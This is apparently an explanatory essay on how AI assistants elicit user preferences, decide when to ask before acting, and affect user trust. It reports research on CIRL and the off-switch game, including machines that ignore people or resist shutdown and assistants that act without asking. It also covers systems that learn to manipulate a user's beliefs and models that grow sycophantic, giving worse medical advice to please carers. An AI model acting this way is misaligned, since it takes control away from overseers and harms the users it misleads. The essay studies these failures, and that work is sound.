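Unlike a fixed questionnaire, a language model can base each question on the user's previous answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict the same people's judgments on new cases.

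They used three tasks. The model had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 situations the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings of text the person would accept as a well-formed email address. The last task is more about belief than preference.

Each of the 388 participants did one task with one method. Some answered GPT-4's open-ended questions, some answered its yes/no questions, and some judged examples it made up. Others wrote their own description of what they wanted. For the article task, two more groups labelled real news stories, which the researchers picked either at random or to cover a range of subjects.

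Li and colleagues scored each method by how much probability the model gave to the person's actual answers, with more credit for improving early in the five minutes. Open-ended interviews beat every non-GATE method on articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions on the moral question. Fewer of the differences were statistically significant at the end of the five minutes, so the interviews' clearest advantage was speed.

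People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to answer yes-or-no questions or judge examples. Those who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. On the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles and at 3.9 afterwards. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. An assistant that treated the written rule as final would have rejected that address. Asking about a few concrete cases could have shown that the rule was too narrow.

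An AI interviewer can also waste its questions on one topic. When Li and colleagues tested Mixtral, an open model, it learned that one person loved post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else for over ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario. Mixtral and GPT-4 both date from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

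GATE leaves the answers in a transcript, which the model rereads before each decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) instead turns the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". Its system, CLIPR, looks through sample requests for ways the acceptable options differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about any that the conversation has not yet settled. The user can read and correct the resulting profile.

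In a study with 30 people, CLIPR picked the preferred option in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for a method that learns from users' edits. In less familiar situations, its lead over GATE shrank to two percentage points (87.3% versus 85.3%). People also reported less effort and frustration with CLIPR. However, Hyk and Saisubramanian held the preference profile fixed across all three methods, so the results measure how well each method recovers a given set of preferences, not whether people describe their own accurately.

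### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their later ratings of AI answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Each person then had about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The comparison covers 29,347 rated answers.

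Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were rough stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. The stand-in for "factual and informative", for example, was a count of numbers and capitalised words. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably give its stand-in more weight. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link to ratings. Being one standard deviation longer went with a rating 5.56 points higher.

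This does not show that people are wrong about what they value, because counting numbers and capitalised words measures factuality poorly. The count barely tracked how factual people thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues therefore also used other participants' opinions of how well each model did on each quality. By this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. This pattern disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality. Abstract priorities might therefore help a company decide which model suits a person, but they give little guidance on how that model should write its next answer.

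Participants' written comments were more useful for predicting how much length would affect their ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so a request predicted what the person would reward later. Adding people's relative priorities from the survey did not detectably improve the prediction. Oddly, requests had no detectable link to ratings made in the same conversation.

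The participants volunteered these requests after reading real answers. A new user who has to pick "brief" or "detailed" on a set-up screen has nothing to react to and may choose less carefully. Chen and colleagues call direct questions about length promising, but they did not test any. Their software for finding requests in the comments missed about four in five. Even a request that reveals something about a person may be of limited use, because adding personal information of any kind barely improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer.

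### Which questions are worth asking

"How much do you care about helpfulness?" is a poor onboarding question. PRISM participants rated helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average, so the question does little to distinguish one user from another. The answer also doesn't tell the assistant what to do differently. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* includes better questions, such as whether the user wants a brief overview or a very detailed answer, and whether they want everyday language or full technical terms. Similarly, a travel assistant could ask whether the user would accept a connecting flight to save $100, instead of how much they value comfort.

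The assistant can also usefully ask for facts that behaviour cannot reveal, such as the lowest price a seller will take, and for the reason behind a choice before generalising from it. If the user answers with a general rule, the assistant can check it against a case or two, as the .edu address suggests. None of this helps much when users do not yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should then help them work it out.

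Counting the bits of information a question is expected to yield ignores how bad a wrong guess would be. Nearly everyone answers a question about nut allergies the same way, so the answer gives little information on average. An assistant about to order dinner for a new user should still ask, because the rare user with an allergy could end up in hospital.

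## Staying unsure and deciding when to ask

To weigh the harm of a wrong guess, such as one about a nut allergy, an assistant needs to estimate how likely the guess is to be wrong. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned this idea into a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He thought the debate between Maes and Shneiderman had pushed researchers into two camps, and he wanted software that acts when it has good reason to and otherwise asks or leaves the user in control.

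His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that they will want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and keeps learning from what the user does. If the probability is low, LookOut does nothing. If it is moderate, LookOut asks the user. If it is high, LookOut opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

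### Where the threshold comes from

Horvitz set the boundaries by comparing expected utilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The value of acting is an average of the good and bad outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, and so is the value of asking:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of asking = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

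When the user wants the action, acting is better than asking because it spares them a question. Call this gain a. When they don't want it, acting is worse than asking, by an amount b. Subtracting the value of asking from the value of acting leaves:

p × a − (1 − p) × b

The assistant should act only if this is positive, which means only if:

p > b / (a + b)

If the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of not asking, so that a and b are both 1, the threshold is 50%. If the mistake is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. The travel assistant that bought a family's flights on a 74% forecast had a threshold of 70%. That would be sensible only if b were about 2.3 times a, and two unwanted connections with children are surely worse than that.

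The same reasoning gives the boundary between asking and doing nothing. If a welcome question is worth c more than silence and an unwelcome one is worth d less, the assistant should ask only when p exceeds d/(c + d). With c = 9 and d = 1, that threshold is 10%. An assistant with b = 50 would then stay quiet below 10%, ask between 10% and 98%, and act above 98%.

This makes a threshold easier to set than in Maes's agents, because people can judge how bad a wrong booking would be more easily than whether 0.6 is a suitable confidence score. But the rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that the assistant is right about 98% of the time when it estimates 98%.

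An assistant can also reduce b by doing less. When LookOut can't determine which day a message refers to, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user. If the guess is wrong, the user loses almost nothing. Saving an email as a draft has the same advantage over sending it.

### A goal that only the person knows

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately and does not cover how the user might help the assistant learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the user and assistant as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, CIRL for short, the user and assistant receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the user knows. The assistant starts with a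 probability for each set of preferences the user might have and updates these probabilities as it observes what the user does.

Because the person and the machine share a payoff, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either as a separate goal. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignores the machine, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

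People who know that an assistant is learning from them may therefore choose differently in order to teach it, and an assistant that assumes they are acting only for themselves can misread them. In the game, the value of an answer also includes its use in later decisions. Asking whether an employer's rule explains why a user chose a cheap flight may not be worthwhile for the next work trip, where the cheap flight is right anyway, but it may be worthwhile for all the holidays the assistant will book.

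Finding the best moves in such games is very hard. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, published the same year, as the first method that scales and as giving effective help in a Minecraft environment with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. So far, the theory offers more guidance on when an assistant that handles email and money should defer than on how to build one.

### Why doubt gives an assistant a reason to defer

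The same team studied deference in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person allow or stop it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a member of the team. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

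Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking adds 8 because Alice rejects the bookings she would regret.

Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking adds only 0.5. As Rob's estimate narrows towards a single value, this advantage shrinks to zero, but it never becomes negative, provided that asking itself has no downside and Alice always approves what is good for her and refuses what isn't.

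If each question lowers Alice's utility by 1, Rob should still ask when he is 60% sure she wants the hotel, but he should book when he is 90% sure. Horvitz's threshold gives the same answers. An unwanted hotel would lower her utility by 20 on average in the uncertain case and by 5 in the confident one. Subtracting the 1 for the question gives b = 19 and b = 4, so the thresholds are 95% and 80% respectively.

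An assistant may also receive wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool and conclude that it should not offer the child an off switch. An adult may answer by mistake or, as Neth points out, the assistant may mishear "no" as "yes". In the hotel example, the uncertain Rob does better by asking, even if asking causes no inconvenience, only when fewer than about 31% of the answers it receives are wrong. For the confident Rob, the limit is about 1.2%. A confident assistant will therefore stop deferring if it has even slight doubts about the user's judgment or about whether it heard the answer correctly.

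An assistant may also know things the user doesn't. *The Oversight Game* cites work showing that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. Ordinary assistants can partly address this by including the relevant facts in their questions. "Shall I book the Grand?" is a poor question if the user has a bad knee and the assistant has just read that the hotel's lift is broken.

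### Confident and wrong

An assistant that stops deferring does little harm if it has learned the user's preferences correctly, but a faulty model can make it just as confident. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are biased against admitting how plain their tastes are.

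The travel assistant can go wrong the same way. Earlier, it assumed that someone who prefers cheap flights still picks the short one a fifth of the time. Its forecast that the user would pick the cheap flight could therefore never exceed 80%, so a 98% threshold would have made it ask about the family holiday. Suppose it instead assumes that such people pick the cheap flight 99% of the time. Just four work bookings then raise its forecast to 98.4%, and it buys the family's flights without asking because that probability is wrong, even though the threshold is high enough.

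*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error can make a machine ignore the person. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says and however much it learns about them. The person's preferences make that a disaster half the time, so the disaster happens in 5% of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the person could ever gain.

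Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help on its own, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey. It helps to add a hard-coded rule that the machine must stop when told. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the machine can find a way around the rule.

Designers therefore still have to describe what people want, even when the assistant is uncertain about it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that CIRL replaces specifying a goal with specifying which goals are possible and how likely each one is.

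A wrong model of what people want can make a machine too disobedient, but the kind of error matters. In simulations for *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found that a machine whose model left out some of the features people cared about could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A machine whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned to do as well as possible. Designers should therefore err towards giving an assistant too many possible explanations for a user's behaviour rather than too few.

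In the flights example, adding one possible explanation is enough to make the overconfident assistant ask. If it starts with a 50% chance that an employer's rule governs the work bookings, four of those bookings raise its forecast for the family holiday to only 76%, which is too low for it to act without asking.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The machine obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. Many sets of preferences could explain a single order, so the machine should nearly always find one that fits. If it often can't, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, a machine that used this test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally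 well when none were.

Carey answers that a system that guards against some kinds of error is still exposed to the others. The travel assistant would probably pass the test, since a preference for low prices fits every work booking. Richer models and early obedience are worth having, but the argument also supports adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about the user, such as the explicit rules Cursor recommends.

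Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that keeping an assistant unsure of everything makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as the assistant has more actions to choose from. In their simulations, people did best when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

### Learning how often to ask

How much a question bothers the user depends partly on when it comes. Horvitz noted that a system needs to be more confident before acting when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help is worse then. It can act with less confidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. LookOut also waits before offering anything. Horvitz's team timed how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message up to a point, then levelled off. If the user ignores a question, LookOut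 apologises and disappears. These measures make questions less annoying but don't reduce how many the system asks.

A more recent idea is to learn how many questions each user will tolerate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefIx* that an agent can complete a task correctly and still frustrate the user by constantly asking for confirmation. They built a test of whether agents can pick up 31 preferences about how to interact. Three concern confirmation: "each" means asking before every action, "batch" means asking once for a group of related actions, and "silent" means never asking.

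GPT-4.1 played the users and showed each preference through its behaviour, for instance by getting impatient when asked to confirm something, without ever stating it. Four AI models worked through 283 tasks, with and without an earlier conversation from which to infer the preference, and the same four models then judged the results. With the earlier conversation, the average rating for how well an agent's behaviour fitted the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, since only the agents with the earlier conversation were told that needless interaction would count against them.

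The models also made more of the correct tool calls when they had the history. But Li and colleagues scored accuracy as the share of expected calls that the agent made, which doesn't penalize extra calls. An agent that made every expected call and also sent the user's address to a stranger would score 100%. PrefIx is reasonable evidence that agents can learn to ask less often, but it can't show how much harm the questions they skipped would have prevented.

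Asking for confirmation prevents mistakes and also reveals them. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of purchases wrong, and a mistaken purchase is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question. While it asks every time, an attentive user rejects five purchases in every hundred. Its recorded accuracy is 95%, below the 98% needed to act without asking, so it keeps asking. Then it infers from the user's impatience that they would rather not be asked, and it stops. If the user notices only one in five of the later mistakes, the assistant records one error per hundred purchases. It now appears to be 99% reliable, which is enough to justify not asking, although it is no better than before. On average, buying without asking is worse than asking by 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.55 per purchase, where an unnecessary question counts as 1.

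The assistant can respect the user's impatience and still ask before some actions. A dislike of questions increases a, the benefit of sparing the user one, but doesn't reduce b, the harm done by a wrong action. The table shows how the threshold changes for three actions, with invented values of b, when an assistant learns that questions bother the user five times as much as it had assumed.

| Action | b | Threshold when a = 1 | Threshold when a = 5 |
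|---|---|---|---|
| File an email | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 50 | 98% | 91% |
| Give a stranger the user's address | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The assistant can now file most emails without asking, but it still needs to be nearly certain before giving out an address. A blanket "silent" setting would effectively set all three thresholds to zero, so the assistant has to apply the threshold to each action separately. It also has to estimate p separately for each kind of action.

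Someone still has to choose b. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly. Even a well-chosen b can't correct an inflated p, and current models sometimes act on an old preference when they should ask. Given Robb's template for buyers, an assistant might have been more than 99.9% sure that he wanted this buyer to have his address. A fixed rule to ask before giving out a home address would still have caught the mistake.

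## Preferences that change and that the assistant helps to change

An assistant can watch a user, ask them questions or stay unsure about what they want, but each approach assumes that the user already wants something in particular. Psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that people often don't. Slovic thinks that people asked about a complex or unfamiliar choice, such as a job or a surgical treatment, work out their preferences as they answer. He compares them to an umpire in an old baseball story who says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them.

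His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

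People seem to focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the odds when they choose. Similarly, a travel assistant might find that a user prefers one hotel when asked to choose between two, but the other when asked what they would pay for each. Neither question is inherently better at revealing the true preference.

Economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version of the experiment to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The argument is therefore weaker for choices people make often. An assistant may well find a stable preference in someone who buys lunch every day, because that person has had plenty of repetition and feedback, while someone choosing a first hearing aid has had neither.

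### Learning what to want

*Beyond expert users* turns this idea into a model of shoppers called CoPref. Shoppers can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked, but they need to see examples for others and need an explanation for a few. Economists call these three kinds search, experience and credence features. A novice hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of a boot's tread, can't say how deep it should be, although it affects where they can walk safely.

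In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any preference a person wrote down, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would last.

The same team built CoShop, a test in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. The researchers modelled each shopper on a real person and chose as the target an item that person had bought or rated highly. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then.

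Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to talk to the shopper, the shopper got the right item only 27.6% of the time. The highest score for any model was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes, and the best result on books was 20%. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but rarely explained technical features. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are probably out of date.

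Two of the agents did worse on all three kinds of product when given the shopper's past purchases or ratings. Replacing the agents' item descriptions with complete ones helped, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36% to 46%, because shoppers learned about features they hadn't considered.

CoShop supports only part of Slovic's case. Its shoppers never change their minds. They discover preferences that the researchers fixed by choosing the target, so an agent can fail to teach them but can't talk them into wanting something else. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes a shopping test whose simulated users also develop new wishes during the conversation and give some up when nothing on sale fits.

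### Acting against one's own wishes

People can also know what they want and do something else. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away.

Their model splits a person using a media platform into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, the person can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. Each item tempts it with probability p. An item is worth v to the considered self while it is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time spent on any item could have produced W elsewhere. This gives:

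average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those they consumed on impulse. The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 80% | 50% | 6 | 4 |
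| Much more tempting | 80% | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 80% | 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting | 90% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell the last two rows apart. If it keeps making the content more tempting, visits get longer until p passes 83.3%, when the considered self decides that visiting isn't worth it and the user abruptly quits. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want.

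Temptation isn't always bad, since content can become both more tempting and more valuable. The model also assumes that the considered self's wishes are the real ones, which is debatable. Still, the model applies uncomfortably well to an assistant that learns from accepted suggestions. In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit, but an assistant that suggests a takeaway unprompted to someone tired and working late makes that decision for them.

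### A choice that confirms itself

Repeated suggestions can make a random choice look like a preference. For example, a user might like Thai and Italian food equally. Her assistant starts by assuming a 50% chance that she has no preference and a 50% chance that she prefers Thai. A preference for Thai would make her four times as likely to pick any given Thai restaurant as any given Italian one. On the first evening, the assistant lists five of each, and she happens to pick Thai. The assistant raises its estimate of the chance that she prefers Thai to 62%, and from then on it lists eight Thai restaurants and two Italian ones.

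She still picks at random. Over the next ten evenings she picks Thai eight times and Italian twice, the average result of picking at random from those lists. If the assistant assumes each list was evenly split, it calculates a 92% probability that she prefers Thai.

The assistant should have compared her picks with the lists it showed her. Someone who preferred Thai would have picked it about 94% of the time from lists like these, and someone with no preference would have picked it 80% of the time. After correcting for this, the chance that she prefers Thai falls to 34%. But the assistant can make the correction only if it has a record of what it showed her, which a stored statement such as "usually picks Thai" leaves out.

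Besides misleading the assistant, the loop may change the user, who gets to know the Thai menus and comes to like them more. The assistant's guess would then be right partly because the assistant acted on it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system might learn to do this. In one example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory it shows him at −100 and, once converted, rates each later one at 100. A system that maximises the total of his ratings will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

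A system that maximised what Bob wanted at the start would protect him here, but it could also trap him. If he began as a conspiracy theorist and later had doubts, the system would try to draw him back into his old beliefs. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait gets a click now and erodes trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples show that the incentive for such influence can arise, but give little evidence of how strong it is in any current assistant.

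### Narrower answers and more agreement

Several 2026 studies measured how stored preferences affect an assistant's answers. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 preferences from real conversations with a related question that left room for other answers. For example, someone who liked Python for one kind of programming might ask which language to use for another. The researchers collected ten answers to each question from six models and counted how many were meaningfully different.

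On average, the spread of answers, measured as entropy, was 34.7% lower with a memory system than when the model read the user's whole history. Reading the whole history gave almost the same spread as having no history. GPT-6 Sol gave 3.67 different answers with no history, 3.54 with all of it and 2.16 with a memory system called mem0. The narrowing therefore seems to come mostly from selecting a few relevant memories to show the model. Neither asking for varied answers nor making the model's word choice more random removed the difference.

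Narrower answers can be good, since people use recommendations to avoid reading about everything. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, therefore counted only options useful to the specific user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of these without any information about the user and 34% with the user's profile. The useful options that the 13 tested models left out also varied with attributes such as gender and age. An AI model labeled which options were useful, though human reviewers agreed with its labels 84% of the time.

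The same study found that profiles made models more agreeable. On questions that called for a neutral answer, reversing the preference in the user's profile reversed 94.8% of the answers. Following the user's preference that closely would have been appropriate for a question about where to eat. Telling a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information removed most of the irrelevant personal references, but restored much less of the lost variety and neutrality.

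Memory can even change an assistant's answers about facts. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked factual questions after conversations containing a misleading belief or preference, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56–63% with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. A warning to use memory only when appropriate improved its answers if a memory conflicted with evidence, but made it 13–21% worse at using preferences that were relevant. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

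Agreement can also build up within one conversation. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) had simulated parents, pet owners and carers ask for medical advice, so the consequences would often fall on someone other than the user. Among cases where Claude Sonnet 5 first answered a neutral question appropriately, it gave inappropriate advice within five turns in 19% of neutral conversations and in 70% of conversations where the carer wanted a worse treatment.

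These studies measure how stored or stated preferences affect an assistant's answers. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, and none of the studies followed real users to see whether narrower answers narrowed their tastes. The evidence for that effect is still mostly theoretical.

### What the provider gains

Providers have their own reasons to want users' trust early. A user who connects their accounts and grants standing permissions on the first day gives the company data and a reason to expect continued payments, since switching to a rival would mean another cold start. If the trust turns out to be premature, the user bears much of the harm, as Robb did.

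A company funded by subscriptions has to keep its customers satisfied, so it has more reason to serve them than a company funded by advertisers does. But it can win trust by making its assistant reliable or just making it seem reliable, and a new user can hardly tell which it has done.

Differences between users also make an assistant harder and more expensive to run. The assistant has to ask questions that people find tiresome, and the company has to support more shops, services and unusual requests. The company may spend less if its users come to want the same few things, and it could bring this about without planning to. If users accept more suggestions from a version that steers them towards popular options, and the company keeps whichever version gets more acceptances, it will end up steering them.

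Competition pushes the other way, because a company can charge more for an assistant that fits unusual tastes. The memory studies can't show which pressure is stronger, because the researchers ran the memory systems themselves and had nothing to sell. They still found narrowing, so removing commercial motives would not be enough to solve the problem, though those motives could make it worse.

### Telling help from manipulation

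Influence isn't wrong in itself. A friend who takes someone to their first Thai restaurant may permanently change that person's taste in food, and the person will probably be grateful. People go to tutors and therapists to change. An assistant that never affected what its user wanted couldn't explain lug depth to a hiker, because the explanation might change which boots the hiker wants.

Gratitude afterwards is a poor test, though, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is grateful too. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter one. An assistant's behaviour passes if the person would prefer it to having no assistant, judged by their current preferences and by every other set they might come to have. Bob's conversion fails because he would have objected to it beforehand. But failing under one set of preferences is enough to rule a behaviour out, and in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. Designers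 also can't find out all the preferences a user might develop.

It is easier to examine how the influence works. Explaining lug depth gives the hiker a true reason, which they can check or reject and use to judge boots from any shop. Hiding good options works only while the user doesn't know about it. A useful test is whether a suggestion would still persuade the user if they knew why the assistant made it and what it had left out. "You usually pick Thai" is less persuasive to someone who knows that most of the restaurants on the list were Thai. Slovic reports a similar view from the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating them.

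Designers can also have an assistant occasionally show a list that ignores the user's profile. If the user keeps picking Thai food from lists split evenly among cuisines, she probably prefers it now. Designers can't tell from her picks whether the assistant caused the preference, but the lists give her a fair chance to choose something else.

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is harder. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant could remind her of the original instruction and her reason for it, then let her decide. That would be honest and leave her in control, but it would favor her later instruction over her original one, which was to refuse.

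## Two accounts of how repeated use affects trust

As an assistant learns what its user wants, the user learns how much to rely on it. Long before AI assistants existed, researchers studied how people, mostly pilots and industrial plant operators, learn how much to rely on automation. Their work supports both a learning account, in which people come to check less but in the right places, and a complacency account, in which the automation's success leads them to check too little.

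### Learning when to rely on a machine

Psychologist Bonnie Muir argued in the 1980s that people come to trust machines much as they do other people. She adapted a theory of close relationships, in which a person first finds a partner's behaviour predictable, then judges the partner dependable, and finally has faith in them to cope with whatever comes up.

Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), tested the theory on people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. They used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise did the job by hand.

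Later work supported the stages less well. Faith came first for these operators, who had read what the automation was for before they saw it work. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. Lee and See had already argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust follows no fixed order and depends on whether people know about the system's past performance, how it works or what its designers meant it to do. Someone setting up Muse has Meta's description of its purpose but no record of its performance, so they have to start with something like faith.

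Trust alone does not settle whether people hand over a task. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a thesis supervised by Moray, John Lee reported four experiments with another simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators chose how much to use each of three automatic controllers, and rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. In simplified form, his model of their choices is:

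use now = φ × use last time + A × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Here φ measures how much people stick with what they did last time, and A measures how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence. Other things being equal, someone who trusts an assistant at 7 out of 10 will tend to let it search for flights if she rates her own ability at 5, and to do the search herself if she rates her ability at 9.

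The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar results. The fit is close partly because the model includes a term for personal bias. The model only predicts what people will do given their trust and self-confidence, and either can be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their performance and was exactly as accurate.

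People's responses to different faults are better evidence that they learn where a system fails. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant error. Similarly, a user whose assistant always puts overseas meetings in the wrong time zone can check only the times of those meetings.

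### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can fail to match what a system can do. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust is right. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system, or to the right time and situation. The table uses invented figures to show how each can go wrong. Its last three columns give the reliability that three users expect from the same assistant.

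| Task | Actual reliability | Poor calibration | Poor resolution | Poor specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File email | 98% | 78% | 89% | 86% |
| Draft replies | 90% | 70% | 87% | 86% |
| Book travel | 70% | 50% | 82% | 86% |

The user with poor calibration underestimates the assistant's reliability by 20 percentage points on every task. The user with poor resolution ranks the tasks correctly, but their trust varies by only 7 points across tasks whose reliability varies by 28. The user with poor specificity trusts the assistant equally on every task. The last two users are right on average, but they trust the assistant far too much with booking travel.

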